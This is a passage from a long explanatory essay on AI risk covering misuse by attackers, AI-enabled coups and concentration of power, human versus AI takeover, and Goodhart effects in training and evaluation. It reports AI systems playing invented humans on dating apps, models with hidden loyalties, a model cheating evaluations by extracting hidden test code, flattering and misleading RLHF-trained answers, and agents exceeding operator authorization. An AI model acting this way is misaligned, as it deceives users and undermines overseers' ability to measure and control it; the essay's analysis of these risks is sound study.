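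LeCun's spam filter would also have to reach the people who need it. Anthropic found that a company in China had built more than 20 dating apps on which Claude played invented people. In two weeks, more than 4,700 of these characters talked with at least 25,000 users. The company had told the users that everyone on the service was human. A good assistant might have warned them, but they would have had to suspect something before they thought of using AI to check, while the company already had AI in every conversation.

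Anthropic gives the same reason for continuing to release capable models, saying that the abilities attackers exploit are also crucial for defence. Its own investigators used Claude to analyse the GTG-1002 data. The argument is reasonable for computer security, where victims can often restore their systems and learn from the attack. Even there, some losses are permanent, since the Mexican agencies can change their passwords but can't make citizens' exposed tax records private again.

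### When one success is enough

A vaccine protects a population roughly as a patch protects a program, but people have to develop, test, manufacture and distribute it while the disease spreads. They may also start late because, as Anthropic notes, a deliberate release of one of the viruses in its cases would be hard to distinguish from a natural outbreak.

For harm of this kind, the average number of successful attacks matters less than the chance that there will be any. If n attackers each make one independent attempt, and each attempt succeeds with probability q, then

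chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

The table continues the illustration of the 100 people with harmful intent. The success rates are assumptions too.

| Capable attackers | Chance that each succeeds | Expected successes | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.05 | 5% |
| 20 | 5% | 1 | 64% |
| 20 | 1% | 0.2 | 18% |
| 20 | 0.26% | 0.05 | 5% |
| 100 | 5% | 5 | 99.4% |

When the tool raises the number of capable attackers from one to 20, stopping 95% of attempts is no longer enough. If defenders use AI to cut each attempt's chance of success from 5% to 1%, the chance of a disaster is still more than three times the original 5%. To bring it back to 5%, they would have to stop 99.74% of attempts. If the harm were a theft costing each victim the same amount, society could compare the expected losses with the tool's benefits, but that comparison is much less reassuring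 when a single success could kill millions.

The last row resembles a situation in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (a mixture of benefits and harms). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. In his main example, physics turned out differently and anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Everyone with the intent would then have the ability, so the last factor in the attacker model would be close to one.

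Bostrom's hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless they greatly change how they govern themselves. Devastation here means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output lasting over a decade. Today, governments can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things nearly everyone condemns, states can't reliably solve problems that require all of them to cooperate, and a few people would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

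An AI tool that isn't itself a black ball could still let one person use a dangerous technology that now takes a team of specialists. Nothing in the 2025 and 2026 cases comes close to this, as they involve stolen data, fraud, propaganda and research that might never lead to a weapon. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that even a civilization-scale disaster would not by itself show that extinction was likely, because the harm would also have to spread, and attempts to stop it and recover from it would have to fail. They want separate evidence for each of these steps, since people live in many places and some would adapt. Their argument makes extinction through misuse look harder than the table might suggest, but it gives little reason to think a disaster at Bostrom's 15% threshold is unlikely.

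Bostrom considered several ways to leave the vulnerable condition. People could hold back a dangerous technology or try to reduce the number who would use it for mass destruction, but he doubted that either would be enough in general. He gave more attention to much stronger global governance and to policing that could stop almost any individual before an attack. At its most extreme, this policing would mean continuous surveillance of everyone. A government with that power could perhaps stop 99.74% of attackers, but it could also use the system against its critics.

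## Concentration of power: when a few people have the strongest tools

A government that turned a surveillance system against its critics would need people to run it. Technicians maintain the cameras, officials decide whom to watch, and police make the arrests. Any of them could refuse to help or could warn the victims, which limits what even a dictator can do. AI that did the same work would weaken that limit, even if it had no goals of its own.

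### The people who can refuse

Suppose a leader has an illegal plan that needs the cooperation of n people. Each refuses with probability r, they decide independently, and one refusal is enough to stop the plan. Then

chance of success = (1 − r)ⁿ

If a plan needs all 50 people involved to cooperate, and each refuses 10% of the time, it succeeds about 0.5% of the time. If obedient AI systems replace 45 of them, it succeeds about 59% of the time. The leader hasn't had to persuade anyone, and each of the five remaining people is as likely to refuse as before.

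AI systems that sometimes refused would not fully restore the check, because 45 copies of one model would probably all respond alike, while 45 people would decide separately. If the model had a 10% chance of refusing, the copies together would be equivalent to one extra person, and the plan would still succeed 53% of the time. Current models may refuse more often than that. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) found that 24 models refused an average of 41.3% of requests to take power from a whole society. But a leader who controlled a model's training could make it refuse less often.

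The formula's least realistic assumption is that people choose independently. Singh, in *Seizing Power*, studied 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and drew on 300 hours of interviews with participants. He describes a coup as a coordination game, in which each soldier has a reason to do whatever the others do. Soldiers can't easily tell whether a coup is succeeding, and The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* notes that choosing the wrong side is dangerous for them. According to Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*, plotters therefore try to convince the armed forces that nearly everyone in the military already supports them. One way is to seize the main radio station.

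Suppose the plotters manage to look like winners nine times in ten. Each person refuses 1% of the time when the plotters look like winners and 91% of the time when they look like losers, which still averages 10%. The plan then succeeds 54% of the time with 50 people and 86% of the time with five. Automation makes less difference than before because the 50 people were already a much weaker check.

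If the plotters look like winners only one time in ten, replacing 45 people with machines raises the chance of success from 6% to just under 10%. Automation would help the plotters more if it also changed what people expected. A soldier who knows the machines will obey no longer has to wonder what 45 colleagues will do, and may join because the outcome seems certain.

### How AI could help someone stage a coup

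Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how one person or a small group could use AI to seize control of a state. It considers AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking, which it describes as far beyond the systems of 2025. It names heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects as the most likely plotters.

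One danger is a machine workforce loyal to a single leader. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a military replaces soldiers with robots during a crisis with a rival power. The robots are trained to follow both the law and the head of state, but their training doesn't make clear which should prevail if the two conflict, so they would obey some illegal orders. Fixing this is difficult because the robots would have to judge which orders are legal, and in a constitutional crisis the authorities disagree about that. Commanders may also be reluctant to let machines make such judgments.

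A plotter could seize power by automating only part of the military. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions that could keep other forces from intervening. Loyal machines could also help without carrying weapons. Governments often have legal powers they rarely use because they lack staff, and cheap AI labour would let a leader use those powers selectively against opponents. Civil servants who might have refused or spoken to the press would no longer be doing the work.

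AI could also have a hidden loyalty. For example, a route planner could work normally for almost everyone but send police cars the long way round whenever its maker is escaping. It would be misaligned from the point of view of the police, its apparent users, but would serve its maker's goals perfectly. Researchers have already trained models to hide their goals until they can act on them. In 2025, Forethought thought it would still be very difficult to give a prominent system a hidden loyalty without anyone noticing, because it required so much technical work.

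The head of a company could order its automated AI research systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to the head, and that generation could do the same to its successors. With the research automated, there might be no human researchers to notice. The company might eventually supply systems to the military, and inspectors might not detect the loyalty, especially if the company's AI was far more advanced than theirs. Better detection could prevent this, and Forethought doesn't assume that hiding a loyalty will always be easier than finding one.

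The remaining danger is exclusive access to the strongest AI. A few people could use it to plan a political campaign, find legal loopholes or hack military robots. They could also design weapons and build them in automated factories, with no workers to report what was happening. Much of the danger comes from the difference in access, because opponents with equally good AI could prepare defences.

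| Route to power | What the AI does | Does it require tampering? |
|---|---|---|
| Machine workforce loyal to a leader | Carries out the leader's orders | No, if the design openly gives those orders priority |
| Hidden loyalty | Appears to serve an institution but serves someone else | Yes, during development |
| Hacking military systems | Finds and exploits weaknesses for its user | Yes, but only with the systems under attack |
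| Secret weapons production | Designs and builds weapons for its user | No |
| Political strategy and propaganda | Supplies plans and messages to its user | No |

Political strategy is the only route in which the AI is clearly a tool that gives its user answers and leaves the action to people. The workforce and the factory act as agents for a person who supplies the goal. Hidden loyalty is the only route that requires someone to corrupt the plotter's own AI before using it. A developer could rule out both misaligned goals and hidden loyalties and still leave the other routes open.

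Forethought also describes a modern version of seizing the radio station. In its scenario, most officers rely on the same AI adviser because it is better than the alternatives. The plotters hack it and use it to tell every officer that the coup has broad support and has effectively already succeeded. If Singh is right, this would be particularly effective because the plotters could change everyone's expectations at once. They would need to control only one widely trusted source of advice, even if human soldiers still did all the fighting.

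Nobody has yet staged such a coup, so the evidence for these routes consists of scenarios and comparisons with past coups. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that concentrated power alone doesn't establish permanent disempowerment, because attempts to correct the situation would also have to fail, and that needs explaining. Forethought suggests they could fail because strikes and civil disobedience would have less effect if machines could replace the workers, and the new ruler could eventually replace even loyal human supporters. This explanation depends on automation reaching well beyond desk work, since a ruler who needs farmers and mechanics still depends on their cooperation.

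### Gaining power without a coup

A company or government could also gain power by growing faster than everyone else. Suppose a company owns 1% of the world's resources and doubles its holdings every year, while everyone else's grow by 3% a year. After seven years, it owns just over half. It may have broken no law, and it never seized power in a single step.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) explain why growth could become so unequal. They expect AI that can replace human researchers to bring about a century of technological progress in less than a decade. They list takeover by whoever controls superintelligent AI as one resulting challenge, separate from takeover by the AI itself. Aligning AI with human intentions therefore wouldn't solve the whole problem. They think some preparations, such as agreements to share power, are feasible only before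 the acceleration begins.

AI companies are well placed to gain early because they use their own models first. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) describes a cycle in which a company uses its best model to automate AI research, then uses the resulting better model in the next round. The companies furthest ahead are then most able to extend their lead. They might also release fewer models to the public to protect their advantage. Stix and colleagues warn that such a company could accumulate power without outsiders noticing.

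A constant delay before public release can also matter more as research speeds up. Suppose some measure of capability doubles every four months and the public gets each model six months after the company does. The company's internal model is then about 2.8 times as capable by that measure as the public's. If automated research shortened the doubling time to one month, the same delay would make the internal model 64 times as capable.

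The evidence so far doesn't show one company pulling away like this. METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic is uncertain, and rival companies use AI in their research too. If they all speed up by a similar amount, the gap between them won't necessarily grow, though the gap between AI companies and everyone else might.

Other people could lose influence even if nobody set out to take it from them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people keep some control over the economy and the state through voting and consumer choice, and that replacing human labour and thought with AI can weaken this control. Forethought compares the political effect with that of oil wealth. A government that depends on taxing its citizens has a reason to keep them prosperous, and that reason is weaker if most of its revenue comes from a few AI companies.

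In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, Hadshar describes a version of concentrated power in which elections continue. People are getting richer and vote for the candidate who offers the best material benefits, while a small group decides foreign policy and investment and shapes what people read and believe. Qureshi, who interviewed her, summarizes her view that these changes would reinforce one another, because people who have lost economic power are less able to resist and people with poor information are less likely to notice that they need to.

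Researchers disagree about which route is most likely. In *New 80k problem profile extreme power concentration*, a forum post about her own article, Hadshar writes that some mainly fear the head of an AI company and others a head of state. Still others put more weight on changes that would concentrate power even if nobody sought it. She calls her article an interim overview, not a consensus. The route matters because a rule against helping with coups wouldn't stop a company from lawfully growing until its government depended on it.

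### Who has the strongest models now

Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) write in *Sovereign by necessity?* that a few companies in two countries make the most capable models. In June 2026, the United States told a leading AI developer to apply for licences before releasing its most advanced models to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the US. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that a government can now take away other countries' access to the best models, which matters because those models are becoming part of national cyber defence. They think all but a handful of states could only partly replace these models with their own.

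The companies don't have complete control over their models either. In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs call a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War a "warning shot" for future concentration of power. The licence order also shows that a state can overrule a developer, so the balance of power between states and developers matters as well as the balance among companies.

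Slightly weaker models are much more widely available. The 24 models that Martorell and colleagues tested came from seven American and nine Chinese developers, and the two groups had similar average scores, 58.2 and 60.4, on the researchers' capability index. But the researchers chose the models partly for balance and switched off their step-by-step reasoning, so these scores don't measure the gap between the very best systems. Use is less evenly spread. On OpenRouter, a service that offers many models, one model received 40% of all requests to the 24. OpenRouter is only part of the market, but this shows that people can have many models to choose from and still get much of their advice from one.

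Public comparisons also omit the systems that companies keep for themselves, such as the internal model behind the productivity gains that Anthropic's employees reported. Forethought notes that employees can get versions with few safety restrictions, and expects companies to give the strongest ones to fewer people as the risks grow. If AI did more of the research, fewer employees would need access. A few executives could then control nearly everything a company's AI could do, even if the company had many competitors.

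### Whether users would balance one another

In the 2012 debate over tools and agents, one reader suggested giving almost everyone access to a powerful tool, so that users would keep one another in check. Forethought partly agrees, writing that a small group would still find it hard to take over a country if everyone had the same capabilities.

Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) develops a more precise version of this idea, though it is about competition between people and misaligned AI. The name comes from a proof about certain board games in which an extra move never hurts. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy too. The two players can't both win, so the second player has no such strategy.

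Suppose a misaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and people control the other 99%. We can divide the people into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI. If every group can copy whatever the AI does to gain influence, no group is at a disadvantage, and each can expect to end up with 1% of the total. Christiano means flexible influence, which people can gain now and decide how to use later. The same reasoning applies if an ambitious person with a tool takes the AI's place and the other groups have tools as good as hers.

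The conclusion is about average shares, so it doesn't guarantee a stable balance. If 100 equal groups compete and one of them, chosen by luck, takes everything, each still had an expected share of 1%. The assumption would therefore hold even if the result was a dictatorship. To prevent that, the other groups have to stop whoever is winning. Together they would be far stronger than the leader, but if each waits to see whether the rest will act, they face the same coordination problem as Singh's soldiers.

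Christiano lists exceptions to the assumption, several of which also apply to contests between people. Some people care less about the distant future and may not try to influence it. Others may entrust their resources to AI that doesn't serve them. Persuasion can turn people against their own interests, and threats can work because most people would rather give something up than see everything destroyed. People are also physically vulnerable, so a group that doesn't mind a devastated world can use strategies that others would never copy.

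For balance to work, users first need similar tools. Exclusive access removes this condition, but so can different restrictions on the same model. If the public version refuses to plan a cyberattack and the company's internal version doesn't, outsiders can't copy an insider's strategy. Outsiders also have to notice the strategy and understand it well enough to respond, which is difficult if it depends on secrecy.

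Equal tools would not make up for unequal resources. If one company has 30% of the world's computing power and every other user has a tiny fraction, the strategy-stealing argument implies only that the company will keep its 30%. The company could also run millions of copies of a model while an ordinary user ran one. Wide access to a model therefore spreads power less than it might seem, unless access to computing power spreads too.

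Even well-equipped rivals need time to react. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare a tenfold acceleration of technology to a world where everyone is awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. They quote Robert F. Kennedy's view that the US government would probably have chosen a much riskier course in the Cuban missile crisis if it had been forced to decide within 24 hours. Courts and legislatures would have the same difficulty with a company whose position changed greatly between hearings. AI advisers could help them think faster, but people would still have to read the advice, argue about it and vote.

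The competition could also push users to drop the human check, as it does for the trading firm with an overseer. Users might then balance one another only by giving up much of the control that was supposed to make a human-plus-tool system safer.

The 2012 answer is therefore most convincing when power is already widely spread and changes slowly, and less convincing when a few organizations have private models, most of the computing power and a lead that grows by the month. But wide access also puts strong tools in the hands of people who want to misuse them. Sienicki and Sienicki conclude that neither concentration nor wide access is automatically safe, and that much depends on whether people can hold the powerful to account and challenge their decisions.

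### Whether a human ruler would be better than a misaligned AI

Some people would accept a serious risk of human dictatorship if it reduced the risk of an AI takeover. A dictator at least has human goals, but Carlsmith points out that this may not be much comfort once someone has unlimited power. In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson (2025) leans toward thinking an AI takeover would be less bad. He presents this as a rough research note and is less confident in it than in his organization's other work.

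Davidson begins by comparing the average person with the average AI. Evolution often rewarded people for being selfish, and people still often benefit from selfishness when nobody is watching. Developers can monitor an AI much more closely and reward it for being honest and kind. He thought the models of the time already lived up to human moral standards better than most people did, and he expected the same of future models.

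But the average person and the average AI don't seize power. Davidson recognizes that a takeover is evidence of bad values, and that it could be stronger evidence against the AI because its values are harder to predict. Suppose people's values score 0 on average with a standard deviation of 1, while AI systems' values are better on average, at 1, but have a standard deviation of 3. If only those scoring below −1 seize power, the people who do so average about −1.5, and the AI systems that do so are much worse, averaging about −2.8.

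Davidson then questions the cutoff. An AI might seize power because its training failed to make it cooperate and respect the law, even though it mostly wants good things. If willingness to seize power had nothing to do with the rest of its values, the AI systems that took over would still average 1 and the people 0. The strength of that connection is an empirical question, but there are no successful AI takeovers to study.

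Davidson also expects people who seize power to be unusually self-centred. He notes that people can be sadistic or want revenge, and thinks this is less likely for AI. A dictator with nothing left to fear might become kinder, but might also make foolish and very damaging mistakes. Davidson thinks an AI capable of taking over would be too competent to make many of them, though he accepts that a person who followed good AI advice would have the same advantage.

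Davidson's main doubt about AI is that he expects more of its training to reward finishing tasks in automated environments and less to reward kindness, which could give an AI goals that leave most of the future worthless to people. He was writing in January 2025. The 2026 incidents that Bengio recounts, in which agents exceeded what their operators had authorized, fit this worry better than they fit Davidson's description of models as humble and cooperative.

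One commenter on the LessWrong version of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* objected that AI systems trained by rewards often learn goals quite different from the intended ones. Many such goals, the commenter argued, would lead to human extinction, which hardly any competent person wants. The commenter added that even under a terrible dictator, people might eventually build something better, but extinction would end that possibility.

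Another commenter replied that we have little evidence of what people would do with unlimited power, because no one has ever had it. Past conquerors treated some people well partly because they needed those people's help. A ruler who could replace anyone with a machine would not have that reason. The first commenter thought a dictator would want to keep people alive, because most human desires, including those for love or obedience, are about other people. The reply was that AI companions might satisfy those desires just as well, and that a dictator's desire to see others cower in fear would not protect them.

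The case for preferring a human ruler to a misaligned AI is strongest if the AI would probably kill everyone, since most human rulers would leave survivors and some chance of recovery. It is weaker if the AI would have recognizably decent goals, or if people who seize power tend to be cruel. A human takeover using AI could also lead to an AI takeover. Forethought points out that the coup leader's AI might only be pretending to be loyal, and could take power for itself some time after the coup succeeded.

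## Goodhart effects: when the user can check only part of the result

A user who has no wish to harm or rule anyone can still end up with something she didn't want. Suppose a manager asks an AI tool to rank 10,000 job applicants by predicted performance and hires the top one. The tool has done what she asked, and nobody has deceived her. The new employee is probably good, but probably not as good as predicted. An applicant can reach the top of a long list by being excellent or by getting too high a prediction, and usually both helped the top applicant get there.

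The manager uses predicted performance as a proxy for how well someone would do the job. Hard selection opens a gap between the two, called a Goodhart effect. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once people use them for control.

If the manager interviews the top ten applicants herself and hires the one who impresses her most, the problem remains, because her impression is a second proxy. A stronger tool makes the problem worse because it searches further for results that do well on the part the user can check.

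### Four ways a proxy can fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms, and the manager's disappointment is an example of one of them, regressional Goodhart. Selecting for an imperfect measure also selects for the difference between the measure and the goal, so the winner is usually worse than its score suggests. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable with any imperfect measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems that arise when an agent is part of the world it acts on, gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone.

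Extremal Goodhart occurs when the search reaches cases unlike those in which the user learned to trust the proxy. A driver might ask for the shortest route because short routes have usually been quick on the roads she has driven. If the planner's map also includes every farm track in the county, the shortest route may cross a river at a ford. *Embedded Agency* warns that this effect is harder to anticipate than the regressional one because behaviour changes sharply as the search gets stronger.

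In causal Goodhart, someone changes the proxy in a way that doesn't advance the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Long answers may tend to be better only because informative answers are both better and longer. If a user then asks her tool for longer answers, she gets more words without more information.

Adversarial Goodhart requires another party with different goals. Suppose a traveller asks a tool for the hotel with the best reviews, and one hotel's owner knows how such tools rank hotels and has paid for hundreds of reviews. The owner is the adversary, since the tool is assumed to have no goals. The owner has more reason to cheat when thousands of travellers rely on the same ranking.

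Manheim and Garrabrant note that the four Goodhart effects often occur together, but the distinction matters when fixing a proxy. More data would help the manager, and a trip down the farm track would teach the driver something, but the hotel owner can fake each new measure too.

### What the winner is worth

The regressional effect is simple enough to calculate. Manheim and Garrabrant model the proxy as the goal plus random noise:

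score = value + error

Suppose value and error are independent, and each follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Value and error then contribute equally, on average, to a high score, so a candidate's value is on average half its score.

The score has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The largest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 2.51, so the highest-scoring of 100 candidates has an average score of 1.41 × 2.51, or 3.55, and an average value of 1.77. For the highest-scoring of 10,000 candidates, the averages are 5.45 and 2.72. By examining 100 times as many candidates, the user gains 0.95 in value, but the gap between score and value grows by the same amount.

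The user is disappointed, but she hasn't made a mistake. *Goodhart's Curse and Limitations on AI Alignment*, a forum post, argues that people who try hard to optimize an imperfect measure tend to miss their real target. A commenter objected that the optimizer in such examples still does better on average than someone who searched less. The commenter is right in this model, because value keeps rising with the score.

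She can also remove the disappointment by halving every score before she looks at it, which doesn't change the ranking. But if some scores are less reliable than others, she should reduce those more, and this can change which candidate comes first. Suppose one plan scores 3 on a well-tested measure whose errors have a standard deviation of 0.5, and another scores 4 on a rough measure whose errors have a standard deviation of 2. The first is worth 2.4 on average and the second only 0.8, so she should choose the plan with the lower score. To make this correction, she has to know how large the errors are, and *Goodhart's Curse and Limitations on AI Alignment* points out that people often don't know this.

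### When a few errors are enormous

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) that the gain can disappear if very large errors are common enough. A distribution has heavy tails if the chance of exceeding a value falls more slowly than any exponential as the value grows. A normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1 practically never exceeds 10. A Cauchy distribution with half its values between −1 and 1 also has a single central peak, but about 3% of its values exceed 10.

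The table compares the two kinds of error. Value follows the same normal distribution throughout.

| Candidates examined | Winner's score, normal errors | Winner's value, normal errors | Winner's value, Cauchy errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 0.06 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 0.0006 |

With Cauchy errors, picking the higher-scoring of two candidates helps a little, but picking the highest-scoring of 10,000 is hardly better than picking at random. The top score among 10,000 is typically in the thousands, and no candidate's true value is close to that, so nearly all of the score must be error. A candidate with a true value of 2 therefore has almost the same chance of getting the top score as one with a true value of −2.

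Kwa and colleagues prove a general version for a user who accepts only candidates that score above a threshold. If the errors are independent of value and have sufficiently heavier tails than value does, raising the threshold eventually brings the average value of the accepted candidates back to the average for all candidates, which they call catastrophic Goodhart. If these independent errors have light enough tails and value has no upper limit, the average value of the accepted candidates grows without limit as the threshold rises.

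Light tails don't help much if the errors depend on value. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, a user judges very good and very bad candidates perfectly, but her scores for middling ones, with values between −1 and 1, have errors with a standard deviation of 2. A score of 10 is vastly more likely to come from a middling candidate with an error of 9 or more than from a candidate worth 10, because so few candidates are worth 10. Kwa and colleagues state that the winner's average value tends to 0 as the score threshold rises. With these numbers it tends to 1, because the best middling candidates need slightly smaller errors to reach the threshold. In either case, searching harder soon stops helping.

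*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) separates a weak version of the law, in which further optimization doesn't help the true goal, from a strong version, in which it does harm. It proves that the tails of the proxy's error distribution determine which version applies. Ordinary cases contain little information about those tails, so a user can't tell from how well the proxy works on them whether a harder search is safe.

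### Searching for a plan the user would accept

A user could read the tool's plans and reject the bad ones instead of trusting a score. *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a forum post by Raemon, paraphrases a dialogue with the AI safety researcher John Wentworth about why that might fail. They imagine asking an oracle, a system that only answers questions, for a way to cure cancer.

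Wentworth argues that if all possible plans were ranked by how likely they are to work, most plans near the top would involve gaining resources, because resources help with almost any difficult task. On this view, most ways of gaining resources conflict with what people value, because human values are complicated and a plan has to meet many further conditions to respect them all. The argument doesn't depend on an agent choosing or carrying out the plans. It implies that the hard part is finding a plan that works and is also acceptable.

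The dialogue raises two problems for a researcher who intends to inspect each plan. She may be unable to tell which plans are harmful, and she may have to read a very large number before she finds a good one. Suppose one working plan in a million is acceptable. At ten plans a day, she would need about 274 years to read a million. Even if she recognized every acceptable plan, wrongly approving one harmful plan in 1,000 would mean approving about 1,000 harmful plans for every acceptable one. The first plan she approved would almost certainly be harmful.

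The one-in-a-million figure is only an illustration, and the calculation assumes that the oracle draws working plans at random. A language model trained on plans people wrote would suggest ordinary approaches far more often. Developers could also train it to offer only plans that seem reasonable, but the dialogue raises the possibility that this would favour plans that seem reasonable but aren't.

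Richard Ngo, an AI researcher whose disagreement with Yudkowsky had prompted the post, replied that the argument proves too much. He replaced "cure cancer" with other tasks, including beating a chess grandmaster, solving the Riemann hypothesis (an open problem in mathematics), and taking over the galaxy. The argument keeps the same structure but clearly fails for chess, since people have built programs that beat grandmasters without threatening anyone. Ngo accepted the argument for taking over the galaxy and asked why it should also hold for curing cancer. He noted that evolution did little to prepare people for abstract thought, so an AI might surpass them at science while remaining comparatively bad at gaining power.

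Several commenters tried to distinguish safer tasks from more dangerous ones. One suggested that a task is safer if it is easy and isolated from the physical world. By that standard, proving the Riemann hypothesis would be fairly safe and founding a billion-dollar company would be dangerous. Another pointed out that a chess program behaves well because its programmers can fully describe the moves it searches. An oracle that could recommend anything might advise a user playing a grandmaster to ask about his trip to Madrid, hinting at an affair, so that he would prefer to lose. Ngo agreed that a more agent-like system would do such tasks better, but he doubted that people would need one to do them very well.

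Ngo's objection shows that the argument can't establish how dangerous a particular task is. But the argument still identifies what made chess safe. The program can return only legal moves, and playing the game shows which ones work. A user who asks for a cancer treatment has neither advantage, though she can partly limit what the program returns by asking for a molecule instead of a plan.

### The question nobody asks

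A user who checks plans for hidden dangers at least knows there might be some, but the user in Wentworth's *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario* doesn't think of the danger. She asks a future language model to design a cheap fusion generator that she could build in her garage. The generator works as described, and she publishes the design so that everyone can have clean power. The design is also easy to turn into a bomb. She would have learned this if she had asked the model, but she didn't think to ask, and she can't retract the design now that it is public.

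The tool's answer in this story contains no error. The user judged the design only by whether the generator produced power, which left its other properties to chance. Wentworth argues that this will happen most often where AI is most useful, in problems too complicated for people to understand, because people also don't know which safety questions to ask. He compares the user to a two-year-old playing on a table saw. Some saws now stop when they touch skin, and he would like AI to have similar protection built in. Users would then not have to handle a safety problem correctly every time, because a designer would have solved it once.

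If users overlook a serious danger once in 1,000 projects, the chance that at least one of 1,000 projects goes wrong is 63%. A commenter replied that the rate wouldn't stay constant, because people learn how accidents happen and become more careful. A risk of 1% a year becomes a 63% risk over a century, but if the yearly risk halves each year, the total never exceeds 2%. This reply is strong for accidents that people survive and can study, but weaker for the garage bomb, because the first design to spread might do irreversible harm before anyone learned from it.

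Another commenter considered the scenario a story about misuse, since somebody still has to build the bomb. But the honest user also contributes, and checking that user's intentions would reveal nothing wrong. The physics is invented, and one commenter noted that bomb-makers also need to obtain and hide materials, but the same problem could arise with any design that has a dangerous use its author never considered.

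### What happened when people optimized a proxy

AI developers have studied Goodhart effects closely because they train their models against a proxy. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, a second program called a reward model learns to predict the ratings, and the developers train the first model to score well on those predictions. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) established that the gap between the proxy and true quality grows predictably with the strength of optimization, according to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of later research. Kwa and colleagues add that true quality starts to fall if training changes the model too much. The 2022 paper also warns that its models weren't capable enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately, so its results may not extend to models that are.

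Developers usually try to limit the damage by penalizing a model for moving away from its original behaviour. They measure this movement by KL divergence, which also gives the strength of selection in nats. Kwa and colleagues prove that the penalty doesn't work when the errors in the score are heavy-tailed. A model could give ordinary answers almost all the time and, very rarely, one whose score has an enormous error. Its average score would be high and its divergence close to zero, but its answers would be no better than before. A small number of nats therefore doesn't guarantee that a proxy is still reliable.

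Kwa and colleagues examined two publicly available reward models, and most of the evidence pointed to light tails. They think the decline in earlier experiments probably happened because the errors weren't independent of quality. They also expect that future rewards could have heavier tails, for example if developers train a trading system on profits.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) studies best-of-n selection using a reward model's scores. It compares this selection to an auction, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the prize's value. It proves that, under certain conditions, the average true quality of the selected response changes direction at most once as n grows. Quality may rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall throughout. Both the paper's own summary and the 2026 survey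 call a rise followed by a fall inevitable, which is a stronger claim than the theorem supports, since the theorem allows all four patterns.

The curve has at most one turning point, so the best n is fairly easy to find. Khalaf and colleagues' algorithm, HedgeTune, finds it using examples whose proxy scores and true quality are both known, so a developer can use it only if somebody can check at least some results properly. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that ordinary best-of-n still shows the rise and fall. Its alternative is based on pessimism, a principle from reinforcement learning under which a system assigns low value to options about which it has little information. With this method, results kept improving as the number of candidates grew.

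When the proxy is an evaluator's satisfaction, a model can improve its score by becoming more persuasive. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared a model before and after RLHF. After training, more than 80% of its responses received the top rating, 48% more than before. On a test called Marketplace, it also produced more of all four kinds of misleading language that the researchers measured, including paltering (misleading someone with true statements) and claims made without evidence.

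Flattery does the most damage when the user is already wrong. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) compared a chatbot with a more flattering version of it. When a question rested on a misconception, an AI judge rated the flattering version more validating in 90% of cases. It rated that version more accurate in only 23% of cases, and the other more accurate in 68%. On open-ended questions, the two versions were about equally validating. A user who kept whichever chatbot seemed to understand her better would probably choose the flattering one because of its answers to questions that rested on her misconceptions. Her choice is an inference, since these comparisons judged only the answers.

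People make similar choices at work. A manager who judged the programmers in Demirer and colleagues' data by the number of code changes they saved would have greatly overestimated the rise in published releases.

### Two attempts to judge recent AI work

METR had difficulty scoring a model that exploited its tests. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. In a June 2026 evaluation, METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested on the same setup. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. On others, it used early submissions to uncover information about the hidden tests.

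| How METR counted the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR usually counts cheating as failure, but it doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It concluded from other evidence, including benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied, that the model wasn't far ahead of its competitors. OpenAI had the right to approve the post before publication, though METR says it didn't change its conclusions.

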